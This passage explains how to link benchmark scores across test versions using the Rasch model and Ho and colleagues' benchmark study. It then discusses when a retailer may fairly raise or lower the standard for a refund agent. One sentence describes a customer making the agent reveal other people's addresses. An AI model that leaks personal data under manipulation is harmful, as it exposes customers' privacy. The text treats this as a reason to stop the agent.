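Anchor tasks, which appear in both the old and the new version of a test, can connect the two sets of scores. The simplest method uses the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives the chance that a system succeeds on a task as

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives

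ability − difficulty = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

Suppose the retailer's current agent scores 80% on the anchor tasks, which represent the old test, and 60% on the new tasks. Its ability is 1.39 units above the difficulty of the old tasks and 0.41 above that of the new ones, so the new tasks are 0.98 units harder. If another agent takes only the new tasks and scores 75%, its ability is 1.10 units above their difficulty and 2.08 above that of the old tasks. The model predicts that it would have scored about 89% on the old test. Adding the 20-point difference to its 75% would have given 95%.

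The predicted 89% is a rough estimate. If each of the three scores comes from 100 independent cases, its 95% interval runs from about 79% to 95%.

The prediction relies on the Rasch model's assumptions that ability is a single number and that success rises with ability equally steeply on every task. Applying the model to average scores, as here, also assumes that all the tasks in a set are equally difficult. The prediction also assumes that the anchor tasks have not leaked. If leaked answers had raised the current agent's score from 70% to 80%, the correct prediction for the second agent would be 82%.

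Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Instead of anchor tasks, they relied on models that had taken several of the benchmarks, and left out any with results on three or fewer. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(ability − difficulty))),

where *α* allows scores to rise more steeply with ability on some benchmarks than on others. This matters in the refund example. If *α* is 1 for the old tasks but 2 for the new ones, the second agent's predicted score on the old test falls from 89% to 85%. If *α* is 0.5 for the new tasks, the prediction rises to 94%.

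A single ability number worked fairly well in their data, but it mispredicted how some models would do on particular benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Refund agents could differ in the same way if one is better at disputes and another at simple refunds, so the retailer should link the scores for each type of request separately.

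Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models had done well on them, and it is hard to tell from scores near zero how much better a model would have to be to succeed. New tasks should therefore include some that current agents can do. The researchers also had only average scores for many benchmarks, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the result, even though the answers stayed the same. The retailer has the result of every case, so it can avoid this problem by estimating each task's difficulty.

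### When raising the standard is fair

Suppose the retailer promised to deploy the agent if it scored 85%, and it scores 87%. A manager who dislikes the project now asks for 95%. If nothing has changed except that the agent passed, raising the standard breaks Leventhal's rule of consistency and makes the supplier's work on the original standard pointless.

The retailer can fairly raise the standard for reasons related to the work. For example, audits may show that wrongly refused customers cost twice as much as the retailer thought, or staff may have improved by using their own AI tools. The retailer should state the reason, give notice before the next test and apply the same standard to rival agents and to staff. It should also report the result under the old standard, so that readers can see whether the agent got worse or the test got harder. An agent that met the terms of its contract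 should keep its bonus for that period.

Sometimes a serious risk is discovered after the agent has passed, for example when a customer finds a way to make it reveal other people's addresses. The retailer should then stop the agent, even though the contract did not mention this fault, because customers should not be exposed to the risk until the contract ends. The retailer can still pay the supplier for meeting the original standard.

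The same rules should apply to lowering a standard. A manager who wants to keep the agent might propose dropping the hardest disputes from the test because "nobody could get those right". The retailer can check that claim by giving those disputes to its best staff.
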